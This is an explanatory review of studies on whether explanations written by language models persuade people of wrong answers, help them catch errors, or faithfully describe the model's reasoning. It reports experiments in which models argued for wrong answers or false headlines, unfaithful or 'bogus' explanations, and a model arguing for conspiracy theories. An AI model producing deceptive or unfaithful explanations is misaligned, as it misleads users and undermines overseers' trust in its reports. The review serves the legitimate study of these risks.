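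Using the old ratings as the baseline also weakens another finding. Answers with higher initial ratings gained less (or lost more) after an argument. Palta and colleagues call this a strong anchoring effect, but the new raters never saw the old ratings, so they can't have been anchored by them. Some of the effect is regression to the mean, since an answer that got a high average from its first five raters by luck will probably score lower with the next five.

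Palta and colleagues gave the same items to 17 language models, including eight from OpenAI, and collected 13,600 ratings. Supporting arguments raised the models' ratings of wrong answers by 0.82 to 1.03 points, about twice the change in people's ratings. They also raised the models' ratings of correct answers by 0.25 to 0.42 points, whereas people's ratings of those answers had fallen. The instructions told the models to consider the argument, which may explain some of the increase. The models are dated now, but a researcher who had used them in place of people would have overestimated the effect on wrong answers and missed the fall in ratings of correct ones.

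### Explanations of true and false headlines

Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, included the control group that Palta and colleagues lacked. They had 589 people in the United States each judge 20 news headlines from a set of 17 true and 11 false ones. People rated a headline from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), read feedback from an AI system, and could then revise the rating. The feedback was only a label, true or false, for 289 people, while the other 300 also got an explanation. About half the feedback was wrong.

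GPT-3 wrote the explanations by completing "This is TRUE because..." or "This is FALSE because..." for each headline, and the researchers filtered and checked the results. An explanation counts as "deceptive" here if it supports the wrong label, regardless of intent.

The paper's regression implies these average beliefs after feedback:

| Feedback | False headlines | True headlines |
|---|---|---|
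| Correct label | 1.68 | 3.62 |
| Correct label with explanation | 1.61 | 3.77 |
| Wrong label | 2.39 | 2.61 |
| Wrong label with explanation | 2.64 | 2.36 |

The wrong label misled people more than the explanation did. Belief in false headlines was 0.71 points higher with a wrong label than with a correct one, and adding an explanation raised it by another 0.25. For true headlines, the wrong label lowered belief by about a point, and the explanation lowered it by another 0.25.

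Danry and colleagues report larger numbers for the effects of the explanations, 0.32 (p = 0.009) for false headlines and −0.72 (p = 0.0001) for true ones. These are interaction terms, which compare one difference with another, so the −0.72 does not mean that deceptive explanations lowered belief in true headlines by 0.72 points.

People believed true headlines slightly more than false ones after seeing a wrong label alone (by 0.22 points), but slightly less when the wrong label came with an explanation (by 0.28 points).

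Explanations helped a little when the label was correct, widening the gap between true and false headlines by 0.22 points, but they narrowed it by 0.50 points when the label was wrong. Based on these figures, adding explanations would do more good than harm if the system were right more than about 69 percent of the time. This assumes the effects would stay the same with a more reliable system, but they might not, since people may read a trusted source less critically.

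Danry and colleagues also say that deceptive explanations were more persuasive than honest ones. On false headlines, deceptive explanations moved people's ratings by 0.68 points, against 0.39 for honest ones. On true headlines, the shifts were 0.94 and 0.54. The researchers had not planned this comparison, and they suggest that deceptive explanations benefit from novelty and emotion, as fake news does. A simpler reason is that many people already lean toward the correct answer before they read an explanation. If someone gives a false headline a 2, an honest explanation can move them down by one point at most, while a deceptive one can move them up by as many as three.

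### Whether the reason supports the conclusion

Readers seemed to give less credit to explanations that didn't support their conclusion. Danry and colleagues call an explanation logically valid if the label must be correct whenever the explanation is true. Deceptive explanations of false headlines were less convincing when they were invalid (interaction −0.35, p = 0.02; simple difference about 0.23 points). For true headlines, validity made no significant difference.

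This result is based on very few texts. An earlier version of the paper, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing* (2024), lists four valid and seven invalid explanations for the false headlines. One invalid explanation supports the headline "Dick Cheney Hanged at GITMO" by describing a photo of a dead man captioned with Cheney's name. One valid explanation supports a headline about Elon Musk offering to buy and delete Facebook by stating that Musk "has offered to buy Facebook". Readers may well have doubted the Cheney headline more than the Musk headline before they read any explanation.

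The Musk example also shows how easily an explanation can be valid. The explanation mostly repeats the headline, and any claim follows from itself. Weisberg and colleagues would have classed it as circular.

Danry and colleagues recommend teaching people to spot invalid arguments, but there is little evidence that reasoning skill protects readers. People who did better on a test of resisting obvious but wrong answers were not significantly less affected by deceptive explanations. People who rated themselves more knowledgeable about a headline believed false headlines slightly more after a deceptive explanation (0.18, p = 0.02). They suggest overconfidence as the reason, but people rated their knowledge after reading the explanation, which may have made them feel well informed.

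The 2024 version includes a parallel experiment in which 610 people judged trivia, such as whether the black box in a plane is black. A wrong label alone raised average belief in false statements from 2.29 to 3.48, past the midpoint of the scale. Adding an explanation made almost no difference (3.47). The researchers think people need less persuading about trivia because little depends on it. People also reported knowing less about the false trivia than about the false headlines, and a label alone may be enough to persuade someone who has no opinion to begin with.

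### Second-best answers

In *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful*, Ajwani, Javaji and colleagues (2024) took 500 everyday questions from ECQA and picked a "second-best" answer to each, only slightly worse than the correct one. Three language models, now obsolete, wrote explanations after being told to convince the audience that this answer was definitely correct. Three crowd workers rated how convincing the answer was before and after reading the explanation, choosing 1, 3 or 5. They also rated the explanation's fluency and factual correctness.

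| Explanations by | Answer, before | Answer, after | Fluency | Factual correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.96 | 3.53 | 4.85 | 4.68 |
| Claude | 3.66 | 3.72 | 4.55 | 3.86 |
| ChatGPT | 3.74 | 3.84 | 4.46 | 4.04 |

All three increases were statistically significant, but two were tiny, at 0.06 and 0.10 points. GPT-4's explanations appear far more persuasive than the others, but the "before" column gives reason to doubt this. Those ratings are for the same answers to the same questions, without explanations, so the three averages should be nearly equal. They differ by up to 0.78 points, which is more than the ratings rose after any model's explanations. Even with GPT-4's explanations, the answers scored lower than they did without explanations in the ChatGPT batch. The batches probably had different raters, and agreement between raters was poor. The table is decent evidence that explanations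 can make a second-best answer somewhat more convincing, but it is a poor basis for comparing the models.

The wrong answers were also fairly plausible. One question asks what the government sometimes has too much of. The official answer is "control" and the second-best is "trouble", which many people would defend without reading an explanation for it. Ajwani and colleagues left out some of the more concrete questions because the effect seemed weaker there, so the results probably overstate the effect on ordinary questions.

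The texts tended to present facts selectively to support the answer, reframe the question and sound more certain than they should. Ajwani and colleagues used another language model to look for these features, but didn't check whether texts with more of them were more persuasive, or whether explanations of correct answers had just as many. The instructions had asked for some of the certainty in the texts.

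### Approving, believing more, and believing something false

A person who reads an explanation may rate it highly, become more confident in the answer, or end up believing something false. These three results are easy to confuse, but each can happen without the others.

In Ajwani and colleagues' study, GPT-4's explanations scored 4.68 out of 5 for factual correctness, while the answers they defended scored only 3.53. Raters could evidently accept the stated facts without being persuaded. Claude's and ChatGPT's explanations scored high for fluency but hardly changed raters' beliefs.

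An explanation can make people believe a wrong answer more and still leave them doubting it. In Palta and colleagues' study, ratings of wrong answers rose from about 2.4 to about 2.8, still short of "plausible". Belief in false headlines rose to 2.64, still on the "false" side of the midpoint. An average just under the midpoint can include many people who finished above it. Wrong feedback did, however, leave the average person disbelieving true headlines. With trivia, people ended up leaning towards false statements whether or not they had read an explanation.

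The average change in belief can also hide how many people changed their minds by a large amount. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), people talked with GPT-4o, which argued either for or against a conspiracy theory. Average belief moved by similar amounts in opposite directions (the difference in size was not significant, p = .23). But 16 percent of people moved 40 points or more when GPT-4o argued against the theory, compared with 7 percent when it argued for the theory. The arguments for conspiracies mostly persuaded people that the theory might have some truth to it. A conversation lets the model answer objections, so these figures probably overstate what one written explanation could do.

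Acting on an answer, for instance by following an AI system's advice, is a further step that none of these ratings measure.

### Is it a mistake to be persuaded?

It may be unfair to describe these people as fooled. When readers can't check a claim themselves, a decent argument for it is often a good reason to believe it more. Probability theory supports them up to a point. If $A$ is the answer and $E$ is the explanation offered for it, then

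$$\frac{P(A \mid E)}{P(\text{not } A \mid E)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(\text{not } A)} \times \frac{P(E \mid A)}{P(E \mid \text{not } A)}$$

The last fraction is how many times more likely the reader would be to see such an explanation if the answer were right than if it were wrong. Suppose a reader gives an answer a 30 percent chance of being right, or odds of 3 to 7. If the source produces arguments this good four times as often for right answers as for wrong ones, the fraction is 4 and the odds become 12 to 7, or about 63 percent. If it produces them equally often for both, the fraction is 1 and the reader should stay at 30 percent.

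In these experiments the fraction was close to 1. GPT-4o argued for every answer Palta and colleagues gave it, and half of the feedback in Danry and colleagues' study was wrong. Participants had no way of knowing this. Most explanations they meet elsewhere come from someone who at least believes the answer, so it was not foolish to assume the same of a fact-checking system. I doubt a careful person would have done much better on the headlines without looking them up.

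The defence is weaker for everyday questions, because GPT-4o had no more information about bedrooms and music rooms than the raters did. Reading an argument can still help people notice something they missed. In one item, the question was what Riley needs to do before covering their arms with a blanket, and the correct answer was to get a blanket from the closet. GPT-4o's argument against this answer included the fair objection that Riley apparently had the blanket already, and the rating fell by 3.2 points. In another item, "library" was a wrong answer to where many clothing stores can be found. The argument against it covered malls and fashion districts but didn't mention libraries, and the rating for "library" rose by 0.6. Nothing in the argument justified the increase, though with five raters it may be chance.

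The gap between people's ratings of correct and wrong answers narrowed whether they read the argument for an answer, the argument against it or both. If the arguments had mostly been useful reminders, the gap should have widened. Any one rater may have responded sensibly to a single argument, but the group still became worse at telling correct answers from wrong ones.

Seeing both sides removed most of the benefit to wrong answers, as it should for reasonable readers, but it also lowered the ratings of correct answers by about 0.7 points. Ajwani and colleagues recommend asking a model for reasons in support of several answers, to offset its selective use of evidence. Palta and colleagues tested something slightly different, arguments for and against one answer, but their result suggests that this remedy may make people doubt answers they were right about.

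The way users ask for an explanation can also make it worthless as evidence. A user who gives a model an answer and asks why it is right will usually get an argument for that answer. Ajwani and colleagues got 500 such arguments this way. If the user instead asks which answer is right, and why, the model's knowledge can at least affect which answer the explanation supports.

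## Do explanations that people find convincing help them catch errors?

An explanation that makes people more likely to believe a wrong answer does harm, but similar explanations may do as much good when the answer is right. An explanation can make people accept more answers without improving their discrimination, which is how well they accept correct answers and reject wrong ones. Researchers therefore have to measure acceptance and discrimination separately.

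### Hits, false alarms and d-prime

The hit rate is the share of correct answers that people accept, and the false-alarm rate is the share of wrong answers they accept. Both terms come from signal detection theory. In this invented example, a person judges 100 correct and 100 wrong answers under three conditions.

| | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d-prime |
|---|---|---|---|
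| No explanation | 60 | 40 | 0.51 |
| Explanation A | 80 | 63 | 0.51 |
| Explanation B | 80 | 40 | 1.09 |

A makes the person accept 23 more wrong answers, while B adds none. A and B would look equally good in a study that included only correct answers.

The last column combines the hit rate $H$ and the false-alarm rate $F$ into one measure of discrimination:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

The function $z$ converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that $z(0.5)$ is 0 and $z(0.84)$ is about 1. The theory assumes that every answer gives the reader some impression of being right, which varies but is stronger on average for correct answers. The reader accepts any answer whose impression passes a threshold. D-prime is the distance between the average impressions of correct and wrong answers, in standard deviations. A reader with a d-prime of 0 can't tell correct answers from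 wrong ones, while one with a d-prime of 1 and a neutral threshold judges about 69 percent of answers correctly.

Explanation A lowers the threshold, so the reader accepts more of everything. Explanation B makes correct answers easier to tell from wrong ones.

The share of correct judgements is simpler to report, but it depends on how often the model is right. If a model is right 90 percent of the time, someone who accepts every answer without reading it will also be right 90 percent of the time.

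### Earlier studies of people working with AI

In much of the early research on explanations, people could have improved their decisions just by agreeing with an AI system more often. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) reviewed studies in which people made better decisions with the AI and its explanations than they did alone. In every one of these studies, the AI would have done better still without the person.

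The paper looked instead for complementary performance, in which a person and an AI together do better than either would alone. The researchers found it on every task, but explanations helped no more than displaying the AI's confidence. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) reports that the explanations also made people agree with the AI more, whether or not it was right.

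Explanations from language models seem to have a similar effect. Palod and colleagues cite a preregistered experiment by Kim, Vaughan, Liao, Lombrozo and Russakovsky with 308 participants. Explanations increased people's reliance on both correct and incorrect answers, but people relied less on incorrect answers when the response gave sources or its explanation contradicted itself.

### Hard science problems with half the answers wrong

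Palod and colleagues studied which kinds of explanation help people who can't check an answer themselves. They recruited high school graduates online and gave them mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem.

Each participant judged eight answers from the language model DeepSeek R1, four correct and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for every right judgement. Four of the problems were the same for everyone, and the rest came at random from the full set. The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five conditions:

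- the answer alone
- the answer with a one-sided explanation, which a second model wrote afterwards to argue that the answer was correct
- the answer with arguments on both sides, for and against its being correct
- the answer with the reasoning trace, the long working text that R1 produced before answering
- the answer with a summary of that trace

The paper reports the share of right judgements, $A$, and the hit rate, which it calls recall. Because half the answers were wrong, these two figures determine the false-alarm rate:

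$$F = 1 + H - 2A$$

With no explanation, for example, $F$ is 1 + 0.609 − 2 × 0.538 = 0.533. The second and last columns below are calculated this way, and Palod and colleagues do not report those figures.

| Condition | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted (derived) | Right judgements | d-prime (derived) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 61% | 53% | 53.8% | 0.19 |
| One-sided explanation | 75% | 58% | 58.3% | 0.46 |
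| Arguments on both sides | 68% | 47% | 60.4% | 0.54 |
| Summary of the trace | 65% | 52% | 56.2% | 0.32 |
| Reasoning trace | 76% | 55% | 60.4% | 0.58 |

Another table in the paper gives acceptance rates directly. Those rates differ from the ones above by less than two points, apparently because the two tables leave out different participants. They give almost the same d-primes (0.16, 0.44, 0.54, 0.39 and 0.57, in the same order).

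In the study by Palod and colleagues, people told correct answers from wrong ones about as well with traces as with arguments on both sides, as measured by d-prime, and nearly as well with one-sided explanations. These results don't support the paper's conclusion that traces and one-sided explanations are "persuasive but not informative" and that only arguments on both sides improved discrimination. Traces made people much more willing to accept correct answers (76 percent, up from 61) but hardly changed how often they accepted wrong ones (54 percent both with a trace and with no explanation, by the rates the paper gives directly).

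Part of the conclusion holds for these participants. Arguments on both sides were the only format that clearly lowered acceptance of wrong answers, and overall acceptance stayed at 57 percent, the same as with no explanation. Traces raised overall acceptance to about 65 percent. The two formats helped people tell right answers from wrong ones about equally well, but people who saw traces accepted answers more readily.

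The better threshold depends on how often the model is right. If it were right 90 percent of the time and the acceptance rates stayed the same, people reading traces would judge about 73 percent of answers correctly, and people reading arguments on both sides about 66 percent. If the model were usually wrong, people reading both sides would be more accurate. One kind of mistake may also do more harm than the other. Someone checking a drug dose should worry far more about accepting a wrong answer than about rejecting a right one.

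### How much 25 people per condition can show

All these comparisons are uncertain. If every judgement were independent, each d-prime would have a standard error of about 0.19. The advantage of traces over no explanation is 0.38, with a 95 percent interval from about −0.1 to 0.9, and the interval for arguments on both sides is nearly the same. The study therefore can't establish that any format improved discrimination, or rank the formats. The real uncertainty is probably greater, since each person made eight judgements and half the problems were the same for everyone.

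The clearest difference was in the hit rate, which was 14 or 15 points higher with one-sided explanations and traces than with no explanation, about twice the standard error. Acceptance of wrong answers rose five points with one-sided explanations, but the standard error was about seven points, so the rise could easily be chance. It is still one of the main reasons for the paper's warning.

The paper's main measure, "false trust", is the share of accepted answers that were wrong. It was highest with no explanation, at 47.3 percent, and ranged from 40.9 percent (arguments on both sides) to 43.9 percent (one-sided) with the four explanation formats. Palod and colleagues attribute the high baseline to participants' limited knowledge. This is reasonable, because half the answers were wrong, so people who accepted answers at random would have a false trust of 50 percent. But they also write that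 only arguments on both sides brought false trust below the baseline, when all four formats did.

Before showing each answer, the researchers also asked participants whether they could solve the problem. When people said they couldn't, they judged 46.7 percent of answers correctly with no explanation, 51.2 percent with a one-sided explanation, 56.7 percent with both sides and 58.9 percent with a trace. The experiment was designed for these cases, and traces did best in them, but the margin means little in groups this small. When people said they already knew the answer, they did best with no explanation, judging 80.0 percent correctly.

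### The explanations people found helpful

After each judgement, participants said whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said yes for 83.0 percent of one-sided explanations, 72.4 percent of arguments on both sides, 64.0 percent of summaries and 56.5 percent of traces. Traces were rated helpful least often, yet people who read them tied for the most correct judgements. A researcher who chose a format by these ratings would have picked the one-sided explanation, which did slightly worse than the trace on both d-prime and correct judgements.

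The paper's figures also allow a comparison within each format. This table gives derived acceptance rates, split by whether people called the explanation helpful.

| Format | Helpful: correct accepted | Helpful: wrong accepted | Not helpful: correct accepted | Not helpful: wrong accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided explanation | 79% | 60% | 50% | 50% |
| Arguments on both sides | 73% | 45% | 52% | 50% |
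| Summary of the trace | 83% | 71% | 32% | 18% |
| Reasoning trace | 89% | 84% | 53% | 22% |

When people found a trace helpful, they accepted nearly every answer, including 84 percent of the wrong ones. When they didn't, they accepted about half the correct answers and under a quarter of the wrong ones, so they were much better at telling the two apart. Palod and colleagues take this as a sign that people get worse at detecting errors as explanations become more convincing.

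When people saw arguments on both sides, however, they were better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones if they found the explanation helpful. The comparison between helpful and unhelpful ratings is also hard to interpret because participants judged the answer before rating the explanation, so someone who had just rejected an answer may have called the explanation unhelpful for that reason. Some of the groups compared are very small, and people called a one-sided explanation unhelpful in only about 34 judgements.

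### More persuasive explanations of the same predictions

A larger study, *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), varied how persuasive the explanations were. Its 320 participants each made 20 predictions about real individuals, after six for practice. Half used census data to predict whether someone earned more than a certain income, and the other half used details such as study time and absences to predict whether a student passed a course.

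All participants saw a prediction by GPT-4o, which was right about 70 percent of the time. A quarter saw only the prediction. The others also saw an explanation that the researchers had asked GPT-4o to write in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. After each choice, participants learned whether they had been right.

Before collecting data, Marusich and colleagues predicted that more persuasive explanations would make people follow the AI more often and make worse decisions. Explanations affected how often people followed the AI (p = 0.03), but only neutral explanations raised the rate significantly compared with showing the prediction alone. The increase was smaller with extremely persuasive explanations, which used exaggerated and manipulative language. The share of right decisions did not differ significantly between conditions (p = 0.44).

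It may seem odd that people could follow a fairly good adviser more often and decide no better. If $p$ is how often the AI is right, the share of right decisions is

$$A = pH + (1-p)(1-F)$$

where $H$ and $F$ are now how often people follow correct and incorrect predictions. With $p$ at 0.7, following incorrect predictions more often cancels the gain if $F$ rises 2.3 times as much as $H$. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, Marusich and colleagues found that reliance on incorrect predictions had risen as much as reliance on correct ones, and sometimes more. They suggest that explanations made people less discerning.

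If both rates had risen by five points, though, the share of correct decisions would have risen by two points, and a study with 80 people per condition could easily miss an increase that small. The results are therefore stronger evidence against a large benefit from explanations than against a small one. The evidence that explanations increase reliance is also stronger than the evidence that they weaken discrimination, because the researchers had planned only the test of reliance.

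Two other unplanned comparisons hint that persuasive explanations have drawbacks. About 30 percent of people who saw the prediction alone or a neutral explanation did better than the AI, compared with 23 percent of those who saw either persuasive style, though this difference wasn't significant. People also took longest to decide with the extremely persuasive text, even though timing started only after the whole explanation had appeared.

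Language models that stand in for people can show a similar gap between confidence and performance. In *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026), two models predicted another model's output. When the researchers added a written explanation to the numerical information, average confidence rose from 3.81 to 3.92, while the share of correct predictions fell from 41.7 to 39.2 percent. Performance did not differ significantly across the conditions, and the experiment did not directly measure how explanations affect human readers.

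### Choosing which health projects to reject

Both of those experiments used questions with known answers. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, studied decisions that partly depend on taste. They worked with MIT Solve, a programme that funds projects with a social purpose, on the first round of its 2024 health equity competition. In that round, 72 experts and 156 community volunteers decided which of 48 proposals were good enough to advance.

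Screeners worked without AI, with a bare pass-or-fail recommendation from GPT-4, or with a recommendation and a written rationale. The researchers randomly assigned each screener to two of these conditions. Screeners with AI help were 9 percentage points more likely to reject a proposal. The rationale made no difference when the AI recommended passing a proposal or rejecting it on objective grounds. When the AI recommended rejection on subjective grounds, screeners followed the advice 12 percentage points more often if it came with a rationale. Experts were affected about as much as volunteers.

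Screeners can check objective grounds against the proposal. The more a screener clicked around the application when judging these grounds, the more often they overrode a recommendation to reject, especially one that came with a rationale. Closer reading may have led screeners to disagree, or those who already disagreed may have looked for support.

A later version of the paper, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), covers 3,002 decisions and reports that screeners made better decisions with AI recommendations than without them, whether or not the AI gave a rationale. Adding a rationale made screeners follow the AI more often but did not improve their decisions further. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) describes a newer version in which only the bare recommendations improved decisions, while the rationales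 led screeners to reject more proposals that an independent expert panel would have let through.

The two versions differ on whether advice with a rationale is better than no AI help, but in both, adding a rationale to the recommendation did not improve decisions.

The standard of quality is also less solid than an exam's answer key, because the expert panel's verdict on whether a proposal is promising is itself a human judgement. A screener who followed the AI against the panel may sometimes have been right. Persuasive rejections are still a problem in a first round of screening, because nobody later in the process sees the rejected proposals.

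### Plausible explanations that few people followed

People can also find an explanation plausible without acting on it. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues tested "bogus explanations", which are plausible but not faithful, in *My, my, how can I resist you?* (2023). They told 80 people that an AI named ABBA-cadabra could predict whether a song had come first or last in the Eurovision Song Contest. The AI did not exist, and the researchers chose its predictions so that half were wrong.

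Participants read the lyrics of ten songs from 1980 to 1998, heard 20 seconds of each and made their own guesses. They then saw the predictions and could change their guesses. Half the participants also got explanations from ChatGPT, which the researchers had told to base each one on a randomly chosen line of the lyrics.

Seven of the 40 people with explanations switched to the AI's prediction at least once, compared with 10 of the 40 without. Spillner and colleagues describe the group with explanations as slightly less likely to follow the AI, but a difference of three people could easily be chance. On average, both groups switched on 8 percent of the occasions when the AI disagreed with them. Explanations didn't help people choose when to switch either. Both groups switched on 11 percent of the occasions when switching would have corrected a mistake. When switching would have introduced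 a mistake, people with explanations switched 7 percent of the time, and people without them 9 percent.

The participants with explanations had also guessed more accurately before seeing any predictions (70 percent right, against 63 percent) and spent longer on their guesses, so they may have had better reason to keep their own answers.

Of the 23 people who commented on the explanations' plausibility, only two called them implausible. Nobody pointed out that some explanations mentioned the singer's delivery or the tempo, although the AI was trained on names, countries and lyrics and had no data on either. People reported slightly more trust with explanations (a median of −0.22 against −0.55 on a scale from −2 to 2), but only 31 people filled in that questionnaire.

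These explanations would have looked moderately successful on a questionnaire about plausibility or trust, but they had no visible effect on what people did. The before-and-after design probably contributed to this, because it encourages some people to stick to their first answer. Participants in Palod and colleagues' study usually saw the AI's answer before forming their own, so they had less to defend.

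### What might help people catch errors

Instead of explaining its answer, an AI can state its estimated probability of being right. *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (SmarterArticles, 2026) describes experiments by Cohen, Kraus, Feng and Bloch in which people caught 37.5 percent of an AI's errors when it gave this estimate and 16.2 percent when it gave a fluent explanation. The differences among the four kinds of support tested narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.055). The researchers revised their paper in August 2026, dropping the word "persuasion" and concluding that no single kind of support works for every task.

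Catching more errors doesn't by itself show that people are better at telling right answers from wrong ones, because a person who rejected every answer would catch every error. To measure that ability with d-prime, one would also need to know how often people accepted correct answers in each format.

An explanation may help more if checking it is easier than doing the task, an idea that Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* attributes to the researcher Helena Vasconcelos. It describes an earlier experiment in which people could check an AI's reading of a passage by doing the reading task themselves or by studying its explanation. The two took about the same effort, and people tended to accept the AI's decision without doing either. By the same reasoning, an explanation that points to the sentence that settles the question should help more than a page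 of argument.

Traces may have done fairly well in Palod and colleagues' experiment, despite being unpopular, because a long calculation gives a reader more places to notice a wrong step or a sudden change of direction than a polished argument does. The experiment didn't test this explanation, and participants often accepted wrong answers, either because they missed such clues or because there were none to find.

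Explanations can also address the reader's likely mistake directly. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2025) compared one-sided explanations with ones that contrast the AI's choice with the choice a person would probably have made. In an experiment with 628 people, those who saw the contrastive explanations became better at making the decisions on their own, and their decisions with the AI were no less accurate. People who have learned the task this way have some means of noticing when the AI is wrong, even if its explanation is convincing.

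## Do high ratings show that an explanation describes the model's own reasoning?

An expert on lending could check the bank's letter about the applicant's debts against her file and find nothing wrong, even though the letter doesn't mention that the model refused her because of her postcode. A model that had based its refusal on her debts could have produced the same letter, so no rater can tell the two models apart by reading it.

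Seeing more of the model's text doesn't necessarily help. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) tested whether people could follow the reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 wrote out while solving school arithmetic problems. The researchers deleted one earlier sentence at a time and had the model rewrite a later one. If the later sentence's meaning changed, they counted the deleted sentence as a cause. Eighty people with university degrees then tried to pick the cause from four candidates, 50 times each. They were right 29 percent of the time, compared with the 25 percent expected from guessing.

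In one problem, James runs 60-metre sprints, and the later sentence states that length. One candidate had already stated it. Deleting that candidate made no difference, but deleting "Hmm, let me break this down step by step" did.

The test can mark people wrong for picking a sentence that the model may have used. Removing the sentence that repeated the distance changed nothing because the model could still read the distance in the problem itself. Even so, people were poor at predicting what a deletion would do, and they were not much more accurate when they agreed with one another. On half the questions, at least 50 percent of them chose the same answer, and that answer was right only 40 percent of the time.

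### Predicting the model's next answer

Researchers can get closer to measuring faithfulness by asking people who have read an explanation to predict what the model will answer. How well they can do this is called simulatability. If the bank's letter was faithful in blaming the woman's debts, the model should approve her once they are low enough, and a second refusal would show that the letter misled her.

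Simulatability and faithfulness still don't always occur together. A complete list of a model's internal numbers describes the model perfectly, but nobody could predict its answers by reading them. An unfaithful explanation can also predict well. If most people in the refused district have high debts, "your debts are too high" will correctly predict most of the bank's refusals there. Only cases that separate the two causes, such as a debt-free applicant from the same district, would reveal that the explanation is unfaithful.

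Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, turned this idea into a test for written explanations. It works as follows for yes-or-no questions:

1. The model answers a question and explains its answer. GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a BLT in Casablanca, because a BLT contains bacon and people in Morocco, a mostly Muslim country, don't commonly eat pork.
2. Language models write up to ten follow-up questions that the explanation ought to help with, such as whether it is hard to find pork belly in Casablanca.
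3. Three crowd workers infer the model's answer to each follow-up from the explanation, or report that the explanation gives them no basis for an answer.
4. The model answers the follow-ups, and the researchers compare its answers with the predictions.

A reader of the Casablanca explanation would expect GPT-4 to answer "yes" to the question about pork belly, but it answered "no". The explanation was coherent and factually correct, but it misled the reader about how GPT-4 would answer a nearly identical question.

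The crowd workers had to follow the model's claims even when these were absurd. If a model had explained that omnivores can use chopsticks, they had to predict that it would answer that pigs can too. They used their own knowledge only to fill gaps, such as knowing that pigs are omnivores. Even with these rules they agreed only moderately (a kappa of about 0.5), partly because they disagreed about which other questions an explanation covered. Some thought that an explanation comparing the lifespans of monkeys and humans also settled whether turtles outlive sharks, and others did not.

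### Precision and generality

Let $C^*$ be the set of follow-up questions that the explanation allows a reader to answer. For a follow-up $x'$, let $h(x')$ be the answer the reader infers and $o(x')$ the answer the model gives. Precision is the share of these follow-ups on which the two match:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{|C^*|}\sum_{x' \in C^*} \mathbf{1}\left[h(x') = o(x')\right]$$

The bracketed term counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Generality measures how varied the follow-ups are, using a score $\alpha$ for the similarity of two questions:

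$$\text{generality} = 1 - \frac{1}{|C^*|\,(|C^*|-1)}\sum_{x' \neq x''} \alpha(x', x'')$$

The sum covers every pair of different questions in $C^*$. In the table below, only the question about pork belly comes from the study, and the rest are invented.

| Follow-up question | Answer the reader infers | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is it hard to find pork belly in Casablanca? | Yes | No |
| Is it hard to buy bacon in Rabat? | Yes | Yes |
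| Are ham sandwiches a common lunch in Morocco? | No | No |
| Does Casablanca have trams? | None | Not used |

The explanation has nothing to do with trams, so the last question is excluded. Two of the other three predictions match, for a precision of 0.67. If the three pairs among the remaining questions have similarities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.3, the average is 0.4 and the generality is 0.6. A broad claim such as "people don't eat meat" would cover more varied questions than a claim about pork in Morocco, but it would be less useful if the model's answers didn't match it. Precision and generality were almost uncorrelated in the experiment.

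Chen and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both long superseded, so the scores are mainly of historical interest. Precision on the yes-or-no questions was between 77 and 84 percent. Having the model write its reasoning before answering made no clear difference compared with having it justify the answer afterwards, although one might expect reasoning that comes first to influence the answer more.

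To check the test, the researchers made a model argue for the answer it had not chosen, on questions it normally got right. Precision fell from 83.4 to 38.2 percent, so the test can detect an explanation that clearly does not match the model's answers.

### Plausible explanations were no more precise

Chen and colleagues also had raters score the plausibility of the explanations, which they defined by factual correctness and logical coherence. Each question had four explanations, one from each combination of the two models and the two ways of explaining. The researchers correlated plausibility with precision across those four, then averaged over all questions. The average was 0.012 for the Pearson correlation, which uses the scores themselves, and 0.021 for the Spearman correlation, which uses only their order.

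Raters' plausibility scores correlated modestly with one another, at 0.388 (Pearson) and 0.376 (Spearman). The raters clearly shared some basis for their scores, but it had almost no connection with precision.

Noise in the scores can't easily explain the gap. Even if one rater's plausibility score had a reliability of only 0.388 and the precision scores were nearly all noise, with a reliability of 0.1, correcting for unreliability would raise the Pearson correlation only from 0.012 to 0.06. A weak relationship is still possible, because the correction also magnifies sampling error.

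The result also applies only to a narrow range of explanations, since all four supported the answer that the model had given. Explanations that argued for the rejected answer had very low precision, and raters would probably have found many of them implausible, so including them might have produced a positive correlation. Plausibility ratings may therefore help to weed out bizarre explanations, although in this study they did not help in choosing among four competent ones.

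### Does the explanation add anything?

Chen and colleagues measured people's predictions only with explanations, so their figures, including the 80 percent precision, don't show how much the explanations contributed. A person might do as well without them. Anyone who thinks GPT-4 usually knows the facts can work out the right answer and predict that GPT-4 will give it.

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, added the missing comparison by having 28 volunteers predict GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions, first without its explanations and then with them.

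| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 61.4% | 63.4% |
| Average confidence (1 to 5) | 3.21 | 4.38 |

The accuracy gain is 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which could easily be chance. Confidence rose by more than a point. Practice may explain some of that rise, since the explanations always came in the second phase, but practice should have helped accuracy too. Hong and Roth conclude that explanations help people anticipate the model, but their figures are better evidence that explanations make people feel able to anticipate it.

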